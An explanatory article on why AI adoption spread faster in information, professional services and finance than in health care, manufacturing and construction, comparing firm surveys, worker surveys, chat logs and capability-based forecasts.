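# Why AI spread quickly in some industries and slowly in others

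## Capability, deployed use and which industries took up AI first

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread much faster in some industries than in others. The current wave began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. Within a few years, software engineers, customer support departments and marketing teams were routinely using such tools. Doctors making treatment decisions, lawyers, government offices and heavy industry adopted them more slowly, although they could buy the same products.

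New technologies usually spread unevenly. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, gives the example of industrial robots. The first came into use in 1961, and sixty years later 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots, compared with 31% of those that make transportation equipment. Electricity supplied 9% of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1909 and 53% in 1929. AI has spread faster than either. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles official survey results, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026. These figures do not show why some industries adopted AI first, or whether the industries with a reputation for slowness deserve it.

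### Terms

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. ChatGPT runs on one. An agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks of many steps, with little human input between steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's customer database. When a customer complains about a wrong bill, a language model alone can draft a reply, while an agent can also look up the account, recalculate the charge, issue the refund and send the reply.

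Capability means what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls capability "jagged" because leading systems do well at some very difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. Deployed use means the use of AI for real work in an organisation, and does not include trials, licences or plans.

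The adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or tasks that use AI, and it means little unless the reader knows which of the three it refers to. Depth of use is how much of the adopters' work AI does.

A hospital with 400 doctors might buy a licence for a language model that, in tests, turns a recorded consultation into an accurate clinical note. If no doctor opens the program, the capability exists but deployed use is zero. Suppose 40 doctors then begin to use it, each for one referral letter a week. The hospital would now be an adopter in a count of firms, the same as a software company that uses AI all day, and one in ten of its doctors would be an adopter in a count of workers. Depth of use would still be close to zero, since the doctors would write nearly everything themselves.

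Such gaps appear in US business data. More than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but only about a quarter told the Census Bureau at around the same time that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The two figures come from different sets of firms, so unused licences can explain only part of the difference. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some workers were using AI that their employer had never formally adopted. Other firms had adopted AI but none of their workers used it, which could mean that a licence was idle or that the software ran without anyone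 operating it.

Firms' use of AI is mostly shallow. In the same working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

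In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how deeply large American companies had adopted AI. They scored each company's annual filing from 1, no sign of current adoption, to 5, AI embedded across the business. For 2025, 11% of companies scored a 5 and another 10% scored a 4, which means they had AI in production with explicit financial expectations attached. Technology companies made up about two thirds of the deeply integrated group. A language model assigned the scores, based on what companies chose to write about themselves, but US law forbids materially false statements in these filings, so companies can't exaggerate in them as easily as in a press release.

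### The order of industries

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most useful single source for comparing industries. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, each of which gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. Since November 2025 the survey has asked whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the past two weeks. A supplement with more detailed questions ran from November 2025 to February 2026, and the Bureau published it in April. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), an article from the Minneapolis Fed, reports the results by sector. The table lists them beside a rough description of each sector.

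| Sector | Examples of what it contains | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Software publishers, telecommunications, media | Nearly 40% |
| Professional services | Lawyers, accountants, consultants, advertising agencies, engineers, computer services | Nearly 40% |
| Finance and insurance | Banks, insurers | Just behind, between 30% and 40% |
| Education | Private schools, colleges, training firms | Just behind, between 30% and 40% |
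| Health care and social assistance | Doctors' offices, nursing homes, child care | About 20% |
| Manufacturing | Factories of all kinds, including drug makers | About 12% |
| Construction | Builders and building trades | Under 10% |

Estimates of AI adoption vary with the measure used. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In these surveys, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used it.

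The ranking of industries is more consistent than the levels of AI use. A Gallup poll of workers in late 2025, reported in Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025), found that 50% in technology used AI at work at least a few times a week, compared with 33% in finance, 30% in professional services, 21% in health care and 18% in manufacturing. Only finance and professional services swap places in the ranking.

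The order of sectors with such similar figures is not very reliable in any case. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's figure in the Census survey at one to three percentage points, so finance and education are effectively tied. Professional services may also be a little lower than "nearly 40%", since Allen puts the sector at about 33% at the end of 2025.

The same industries led in later releases. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in early May at 39.7% in information and 33.9% in finance, compared with 19.8% for all firms. An analysis by the office company WeWork, which Poets&Quants for Undergrads published in *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, gives figures by July of 43.7% for information, 37.6% for professional services and 36.0% for finance.

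Firm size cannot fully explain why some industries adopted AI before others. In the supplement, 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 17% of those with fewer than 20. That is less than a twofold difference, whereas information firms adopted AI at about four times the rate of construction firms or more.

Health care trails finance and professional services in AI use by a wide margin, but despite its reputation as a laggard, it is close to the average for all US businesses. It was slightly above that average in all 24 of the two-week surveys between November 2025 and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's table. In the last of these surveys, 27.6% of health care businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The two figures were almost the same after the Census Bureau reworded its question in October. However, people in health care occupations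 reported less AI use at work than people in other occupations in a Census household survey of March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026).

Manufacturing has a low share of firms that have adopted AI, but the share of its workers who use AI has grown quickly. Allen finds that the share using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose by 14.5 percentage points in the year to November 2025. That is a relative increase of about 58%, the largest among the five large industries in the note, and it implies that roughly 40% of its workers used generative AI by then, close to the average for all workers. Few manufacturing workers can be heavy users if Gallup is right that only 18% use AI more than occasionally.

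### A sector is a bundle of tasks

Part of the confusion arises because sectors group firms by what they sell, while each firm does many kinds of work. A company that makes pumps also writes advertisements, answers customers, keeps accounts and hires people. AI may be doing much of the company's writing while its factory machines run as they did ten years ago.

The Census figures are consistent with this. Bonney and colleagues report that 52% of firms using AI use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing are the least common uses. Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it widened the question to any business function, manufacturing's adoption rate rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services. The old question excluded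 AI use in a manufacturer's marketing department, but it would have covered much of a consultancy's use, because writing and analysis are what a consultancy sells.

The sector labels therefore hide some of the most important contrasts. Professional services, one of the leading sectors, includes law firms, advertising agencies and computer services firms, and Allen notes that the published data do not allow a comparison between them. A high figure for the sector therefore does not show whether law firms adopted AI quickly. Garcia Luna compares business functions instead of sectors, finds less AI in legal and compliance work than in marketing, and suggests professional liability as a possible reason.

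Within health care, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. The survey counts drug companies, which are probably heavy users, as manufacturers. It excludes government departments because they are not businesses.

An industry can take up AI quickly for some tasks and slowly for others. Health care, for example, may be slow to use AI for diagnosis but not for paperwork. Any explanation of why some industries took up AI before others therefore has to account for differences between tasks first.

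### Five explanations

Five explanations are in common use. They differ in what would have to change for a slow sector to speed up.

1. AI spreads first where it is capable of the work, and language models are at their best with text, numbers and code, which fill the day in an office and very little of it on a building site. If capability is the main constraint, better models will speed up the slow sectors with no other change.

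2. Organisations hand work to AI sooner where error tolerance is high, meaning that little is lost when a mistake goes through uncorrected, and where verifiability is high, meaning that someone can tell cheaply, quickly and reliably whether an output is right. On this account a slow sector will speed up when checking gets cheaper, even if the models make as many mistakes as before.

3. Rules decide who may do certain work, and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or answer for it, gives the person who signs for a result a reason to be careful about where it came from. A change in the rules should then release a sector in which the models are already good enough.

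4. AI needs records that it can read and equipment that it can act through, and many organisations keep their records on paper or in incompatible systems and run machinery that owners expect to last for decades. Those sectors will speed up as fast as someone pays for better data and newer equipment.

5. An incumbent, an established firm or profession whose present income depends on the current way of working, can lose money by working faster; a firm that charges by the hour is the plainest case. The push should come from new entrants, who have no such income to protect.

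These explanations can all be true at once, and in a hospital they probably are. Separating them requires finding times when one factor changed and the others did not. If a much better model comes out and doctors use it no more than the old one, limited capability was not what held them back. If use jumps in the month after a regulator changes a rule, the rule probably mattered.

Firms' own answers only partly explain why they don't use AI. Among businesses with no plans to use it, 61.6% told the Census Bureau that it was not applicable to what they do, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads. About a fifth had safety concerns and a similar share lacked knowledge of what AI can do, according to Garcia Luna's summary. "Not applicable" is hard to interpret. A roofer may mean that no language model can lay tiles, which is a limit on capability. The owner of a small clinic may mean that the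 patient records are on paper, or may never have looked into AI.

### Why the order matters for a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or its effect on the world, accelerates far beyond its earlier pace. It could start, for example, with AI that speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues consider this plausible before 2030, but they also consider it plausible that progress will slow or continue at its current rate over that period.

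AI research is largely software work, so it belongs to the part of the economy that adopted AI first. Faster progress there may not reach clinics or construction sites at the same pace, and the five explanations imply different delays. If the slow sectors are waiting for better models, a takeoff in capability would reach them soon after it began. If they are waiting for inspections, changes in the law or the replacement of machinery, AI does not speed up those steps, which limit the output of the whole process however fast the rest runs. AI could then advance very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and building firms showed little sign of it.

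## How AI use by industry is measured and why the figures disagree

Judging whether an industry is slow to adopt AI, or has begun to speed up, requires a figure for its AI use. Published national figures for the United States around the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%, mostly because the sources count different things and survey different groups.

### Four kinds of source

Statistical offices and central banks measure AI use by surveying firms. These surveys can represent the whole economy, including businesses that use no AI, but one person answers for each firm and may not know what colleagues do. Allen notes that 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey in late 2025 did not know whether their business used AI. Only about one business in ten replied while the survey's supplement was running, according to the poster that accompanies *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.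 That still produced about 117,000 responses, so the national figure has little sampling error, but it would be biased if firms that use AI were more or less likely than others to respond.

Worker surveys capture AI use that employers never approved. But they miss AI that workers don't notice inside other software, and they depend on workers' memories. Their samples are also much smaller. A round of the Real-Time Population Survey, the main American one, reaches about 5,000 adults, so only about a hundred of them work in an industry with 3% of all jobs.

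AI companies log what people do with their products, so figures from these logs don't depend on people remembering how they used AI. But the logs don't cover people who use only a competitor's product or no AI at all. A company can tell from its logs that programmers send many messages, but not what share of programmers use AI.

Payment records show which businesses bought AI tools. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share of businesses that did at 46.6%, using spending data from Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. Payment records miss free accounts and AI bundled with software the firm already had, and they include licences that nobody uses. Some AI companies can also see the job titles of their business customers' staff. Those titles show who uses the product within a firm, but calculating an adoption rate also requires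 a count of the employees who don't use it.

### Reconciling 18%, 32%, 41% and 69%

The table lists the surveys behind the most quoted figures. The American part of the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues is the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

| Survey | Who answers | What the question covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census supplement, November 2025 to February 2026 | One person per business | AI in any business function | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
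| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | US executives | Seven kinds of AI technology | 69% of firms in the sample; 78% weighted by employment |
| Four-country survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | AI technologies in current use | 69% of firms |

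The estimate of AI use rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. Without weighting, a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees, by Allen's figures. Firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% and have 27% of the employees.

Differences between the size classes explain only part of the gap. If every firm with 50 or more employees had the supplement's 30% rate for its largest firms, and all other firms had its 17% rate for the smallest, the weighted average would be only about 27%. Most of the remaining five points must come from differences among large firms, since a company with 100,000 employees counts far more than one with 300. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* does report rates of 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional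 services and finance.

The worker survey's 41% counts only people who use AI. The Census survey also produces a figure of 41%, but that is the share of employees who work at the 23% of firms where workers use AI for their tasks, whether or not they use it themselves. Both surveys could be right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. Counting only workers who had used generative AI in the previous week lowers the worker figure to 35%, but even then 86% of the employees at those firms would have to be users. The worker survey also includes government staff, whom the Census survey leaves out, but most of the mismatch is more likely due to people filling in Census forms without knowing about some of their colleagues' AI use.

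The executive surveys are harder to reconcile with the Census. Allen thinks surveys disagree probably mainly because they use different samples and units of analysis. The Census Bureau's weighted figure casts doubt on that explanation for the two firm surveys, because their results are still 32% and 78% when weighted the same way.

The unweighted figures lead to a similar result. Of the firms in the Atlanta sample, 27% have at least 250 employees, compared with 2% of those that answer the U.S. Census Bureau's survey. If firms of each size used AI at the rates the Bureau reported for May 2026, a little under 30% of firms in a sample with Atlanta's mix of sizes would use it. Firm size therefore explains roughly a fifth of the gap between 18% and 69%.

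Wording probably also explains a good deal of the disagreement. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing as well as text generation. A factory manager who uses robots would tick an item on that list but might well answer no to a general question about AI. Only 46% of the firms in the sample used language models.

No one has measured how much each possible cause contributes to the remaining gap of more than 15 points. The Census asks only about the past two weeks, and Allen suggests that its respondents may be thinking only of substantial uses. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, and those who agree to take part in a central bank's survey may run unusually well-organised firms.

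### The Census Bureau's change of wording

Goldschlag reports that 10% of firms used AI in September 2025, when the Census Bureau asked whether they used it to produce goods or services. In November, the Bureau asked instead about use in any business function, and the figure was 17.3%. Almost all of the increase came from the change in question, since the old measure had taken more than a year and a half to rise from 4.6% to 10%.

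Ramp had criticised the old wording as economists' jargon, since a software company does not obviously produce "goods".

Multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of the two national rates, does not produce a continuous series for individual sectors. Allen's figures imply that about 23% of professional services firms used AI under the old question and 33% under the new one, while manufacturing went from just under 5% to about 12%. The national ratio would have predicted 39% for professional services and 8% for manufacturing. The rate in professional services was nearly five times that in manufacturing under the old question and less than three times under the new one, although little can have changed in the firms within two months. A chart that joined the two series would show manufacturers catching up fast in late 2025, mostly because the question had changed.

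### Ten tasks per worker

Surveys of firms and industries average over very different kinds of work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use task by task. They couldn't ask each respondent about thousands of tasks, so they first asked for the person's exact occupation. They then listed the ten most important tasks for that occupation from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each job involves. Respondents ticked the tasks they do, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

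Four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026 included these questions. By the last round, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but exceeded 70% in only about one in six. Among individual tasks, the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks at work sites or to collect specimens from patients.

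"Shallow" here means that many people who do the same work have not adopted AI. How much adopters use it is a separate measure. In the survey, the hours per week that users spent with generative AI at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026.

Some people use AI for much of their work while colleagues with the same duties do not use it, and this variation matters for any comparison of industries. Detailed occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in whether people use AI at all. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether people use AI for it, and the task and the person together explain 44%. Bick and colleagues find evidence that using AI for one task makes people more likely to use it for others. An industry may therefore be ahead partly because its workers started earlier.

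The survey recruits from an online panel of paid volunteers, who may be more comfortable with software than other workers, although the sample is weighted to match official statistics. It covers only the ten main tasks of each occupation. Its figures for small occupations are rough because it includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents. At that size, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

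### Why chat logs give a different picture

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published data on conversations with their chatbots, sorted by O*NET task. Bick and colleagues compared each task's share of AI use in these logs with its share in their survey. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, was 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. Correlations between the three companies' logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

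The figures disagree partly because the number of chats about a task is the product of three things: how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many chats each user needs. If 300 of 1,000 workers write reports, 40% of them use AI, and each user needs two chats, they produce 240 chats. If 50 write software, 60% of them use AI, and each user needs twelve chats, they produce 360. The log then shows more programming than report writing, although four times as many people use AI for reports.

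The companies also count differently. OpenAI's data treat each message as a unit, while Anthropic and Microsoft use whole conversations.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the companies classify chats. An O*NET task usually combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, but the companies' software classifies chats from their text, usually without data on the user's occupation. It may classify a lawyer's request for help wording a contract as editing, whereas O*NET would count it as drafting legal documents. "Edit written materials or documents" makes up 15% of the OpenAI chats, yet only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A few such broad tasks distort the comparison, and in each company's data a single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference from the survey. The rankings of tasks agree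 somewhat better than their shares, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.57.

In 2026, Anthropic surveyed users of its model Claude and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of the sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for other things. Inferring occupations from the content of chats would therefore miss most of the managers. Researchers have used occupation figures built this way to study the effects of AI on jobs, and a ranking of industries based on them would have the same fault.

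### One company's customers

Logs also depend on who buys the product. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 4% of US jobs, but about 30% of the respondents in Anthropic's survey worked in them. These occupations make up a similar share of Claude's usage, so Claude's logs are heavily weighted towards programmers.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. Some of them work at OpenAI and the others were its paid contractors, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. They linked 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each had signed up, to industries and, where possible, to job titles. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives and founders 9%, and finance and marketing staff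 about 5% each. Many users had no usable job title. The figures are shares of users, so a small department where everyone uses ChatGPT can rank below a large one where few people do.

The study is more informative about how people use AI once they have it. Documentation and technical writing, technical digital work, and communication were among the most common uses in every major industry group. Industries differed more in which tasks people tried at least once than in which tasks took up most of their messages.

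OpenAI's customers cannot represent firms in general. Among publicly listed American companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-customer. A company that bought a rival's product counts as a non-customer, even if its staff use AI all day. If an industry prefers another supplier because of price or an existing software contract, OpenAI's data will make that industry look slower to adopt AI than it is.

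The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025. A survey of whether firms use AI would have shown no change among those existing customers, because they used it at both dates.

### Britain and Europe

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published in October 2026 by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 British businesses between January and April that year. It found that 32% of businesses used AI, though few called it critical. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* had found about half that rate, one in six, a year earlier.

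British sectors rank much like American ones in AI use. The Office for National Statistics, which surveys businesses with ten or more employees, reports AI use of 58% in information and communication and 13% in construction. Information and communication was also among the leaders in the earlier round, as was finance. The average adopter used about 1.6 kinds of AI technology, up from 1.4 in late 2023. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* survey puts AI use at 55% in information and communications and 43% in professional, scientific and technical firms. It reached only 801 employers, 39 of them in construction, so its figures for single sectors are approximate.

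For the rest of Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. It compares the share of workers using AI in each industry and country with the share of firms using it in a separate official survey. The correlation across 303 combinations of industry and country was 0.86. This is strong evidence that worker and firm surveys pick up the same pattern, although some of the correlation reflects differences between countries. Worker adoption ranged from under 3% in Bosnia-Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg, and a gap that large would produce a positive correlation even if the two surveys disagreed about which industries use AI most.

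### Which statements about industries hold

Allen's note can be used to compare AI use among American firms and workers by sector at the end of 2025. The manufacturing figures are calculated from the growth rates he gives.

| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
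| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |
| All | 18% | 41% |

Information, professional services and finance lead in AI use whether one counts firms or workers, and the limited British figures are consistent with this. Hotels and restaurants are low on both American measures, and construction is low in the firm surveys of both countries. Usage logs and payment totals can't be used to check this ranking because they don't show what share of each industry uses AI.

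The order within the leading group is less certain. Professional services are ahead of finance in the survey of firms but a point behind in the survey of workers, a difference within the margin of error of either survey. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. Information firms are more than four times as likely to use AI as hotels and restaurants, but information workers are only a little over three times as likely to use it as hotel and restaurant workers.

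Industries in the middle of the table change position most between the count of firms and the count of workers. Wholesale trade is well below the national average for firms but above it for workers. Manufacturing also looks slow in the count of firms but not in the count of workers who use AI at all, while health care looks slow in the count of workers but not in the count of firms. Whether any of these three sectors is slow therefore depends on the measure.

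The ranking of industries also depends on what counts as AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* summarises a 2018 survey of 850,000 American firms in which manufacturing and information were the two leading sectors. Fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies then, four years before ChatGPT. Manufacturing ranks low today, in the period of language models, but a survey that counts robots and machine vision as AI may still rank it higher.

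## Forecasts from AI capability and how they fared

If capability is the main constraint on AI use, industries adopt AI in the order in which it becomes able to do their work. Language models could write advertisements and code before any robot could hang a door on an unfamiliar building site, so software and marketing adopted AI early and construction adopted it late.

A good deal of evidence fits the explanation that AI spread faster in industries where it could help with more of the work. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much language models could help with the work of different industries. The estimates were high for industries that process information and low for manufacturing, agriculture and mining, which is close to the order of AI use that the Census Bureau's surveys found in 2025 and 2026.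 The explanation also doesn't require a separate account of each industry's laws or habits. Researchers used it to publish estimates in advance, which can now be checked against surveys of AI use.

### How researchers made the forecasts

The best-known forecast from before language models is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job. They then used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The classifier calculated a probability of automation for 702 occupations from nine ratings in the O\*NET database, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion each job demands. Occupations with a probability above 70% made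 up 47% of American employment, and Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to take them over within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne's method extends judgements about 70 jobs to more than 600 others, so any wrong assumption about what is hard to automate affects the whole list. They counted originality as an obstacle to automation, but ten years later language models were drafting slogans and short stories.

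Eloundou and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, asked more narrowly whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both judged the tasks. The researchers classed a task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time, as exposed with software if someone would first have to build extra tools around the model, and otherwise as not exposed. An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the job counted double.

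The table shows how this works for a tax preparer with only four tasks. The tasks are simplified and the ratings are invented.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about tax law | 2 | Directly exposed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prepare returns from clients' records | 2 | Exposed with software | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Meet clients and go through their papers | 2 | Not exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
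| Write reminder letters | 1 | Directly exposed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum divided by the total weight of 7 | | | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The low score excludes tasks that need extra software, the middle score counts them at half weight, and the high score counts them fully. Based on the human raters' answers, the average occupation scored 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46 respectively. Eloundou and colleagues did not offer these scores as a forecast of use. They declined to predict when anyone would adopt the technology, although they expected adoption to come first where it saved the most time.

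### How well the scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with the AI use that workers in each occupation reported in their survey. In their summary, the scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, where 100% would mean that a score predicted every occupation's adoption rate exactly. The best predictor was a score published by Felten and colleagues in 2021, which matches the abilities a job needs with those AI systems have shown. Eloundou's high score explained 50%, the middle score 40% and the low score 5%. A 2018 score of how suitable work was for machine learning explained less than 1%.

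A forecast that explains half the variation years ahead using only task descriptions is respectable, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular person does. Eloundou's high score explains 8% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI, and under 3% of the variation in whether a worker uses it for a given task.

The scores may also owe much of their success to the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a newer capability score, made by a different method, whose correlation with Eloundou's middle score is about 0.91. When tasks that require physical work are left out, the correlation drops to about 0.4. Some drop is normal when the remaining tasks are more alike. Still, the two scores match mainly in rating AI as able to help with desk work and not physical work, and they match much less on which desk work it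 can help with. Accurate scores for desk work matter most for explaining why AI spread faster in some industries than others, because law, insurance, marketing and government administration are all mostly desk work.

Frey and Osborne's ranking fares worse than Eloundou's in a test that uses software agents. For *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for an agent to carry out a piece of work. The researchers measured how closely the files' descriptions resembled each occupation's tasks, then compared the half of occupations that scored highest with those that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk. Only a third of the occupations in either group were in both. Two random halves of all occupations would overlap by the same amount, so Frey and Osborne's ranking did about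 as well as chance.

That is a harsh test of Frey and Osborne's forecast, which also covered robots. Their high-risk jobs include tyre builders, for whom nobody would write a GitHub file. Eloundou's high score, by contrast, explains 44% of the variation in the agent index. But the index does not show who uses the agents. If a programmer publishes instructions for drafting contracts, the index for lawyers goes up even if no lawyer runs them.

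### Which jobs the scores misjudged

Bick and colleagues also predicted the adoption rate of each high-scoring occupation from its score and the average relationship between scores and use. The table shows some of the largest errors.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
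| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers used AI much less than predicted, and professionals who decide how they work used it more than predicted. The figure for construction equipment operators may be a fluke, because the survey is imprecise for small occupations and the largest errors tend to be in the noisiest figures. The clerical pattern is more credible because it appears in several similar jobs.

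Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills, follow standard procedures and handle confidential data, whereas autonomous workers can try a tool without asking anyone and benefit more from getting more done. Their survey does not test these explanations. The prediction errors for individual tasks suggest that rules and liability also matter. Among workers who prescribe treatments, 5% use AI for that task, compared with a predicted 26%. But half of those who research laws and precedents use AI to do so, compared with a predicted 28%, so belonging to a regulated profession does not by itself keep people from using AI.

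### Adding pay and the cost of using AI

Even when AI can easily do a task, handing it over may not be worthwhile. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a model of adoption on this idea and applied it to a representative survey of German employees.

The model first estimates how productive workers are at each task relative to their pay, then converts exposure scores into estimates of how productive AI would be at the same task. It uses these estimates and the observed use of AI to estimate what using AI costs in each task. If few people use AI for something it does well, the estimated cost is high. The model then predicts adoption where AI gives more value for its cost than the worker does for the wage.

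Suppose AI drafts letters as well as a consultant or a clerk, and each AI-drafted letter costs the firm €4, including the software and someone's time to check it. A consultant who earns €60 an hour and writes six letters an hour costs €10 a letter, so AI saves money. A clerk who earns €20 an hour and writes ten letters an hour costs €2 a letter, so AI would cost more. Both have the same exposure score for the task. This difference in cost could partly explain why clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict.

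The full model accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use across German occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The model has some advantage in this comparison, because Lindenlaub and colleagues infer the costs from people's actual use of AI, whereas exposure scores are calculated without data on use. The inferred cost could also reflect slow checking, legal risk, missing data or an awkward program, each of which has a different remedy. The result is good evidence that factors other than capability matter a lot, but it does not identify those factors.

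### Better models and late adoption

Defenders of the capability explanation can reply that the scores describe obsolete technology. Eloundou's raters had in mind the models behind ChatGPT in early 2023, which could not reliably carry out long tasks. But updating the scores is not straightforward. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied Eloundou's questions to the same kind of data, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6.

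Rankings of occupations are more stable than the levels of their scores. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) had language models from three companies rate occupations, and the models ranked them in nearly the same order. The models considered four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) and agents. They also judged smaller pieces of work than Eloundou's raters did. For example, preparing a tax return was split into gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission.

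Average exposure rose from 12 points out of 100 for the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. Dominski and colleagues then compared the scores with the adoption rates that Bick and colleagues had measured. Exposure to the older machine learning did not correlate with adoption. The correlation was 0.40 for chatbots and 0.57 for both reasoning models and agents, so scores that assume better AI matched adoption more closely.

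This supports the capability view less than it might seem to. In the same comparison, Eloundou's high score from 2023 has a correlation of 0.73, because it already assumed that people would build good software around the models. The new ratings reach 0.77 at best, and they exceed 0.73 only when Dominski and colleagues use the increase in exposure between two stages instead of its level. Dominski and colleagues also asked the raters to consider regulatory and organisational constraints on using AI, and kept the more cautious answer. Some of the correlation may therefore come from these constraints, which the capability explanation leaves out.

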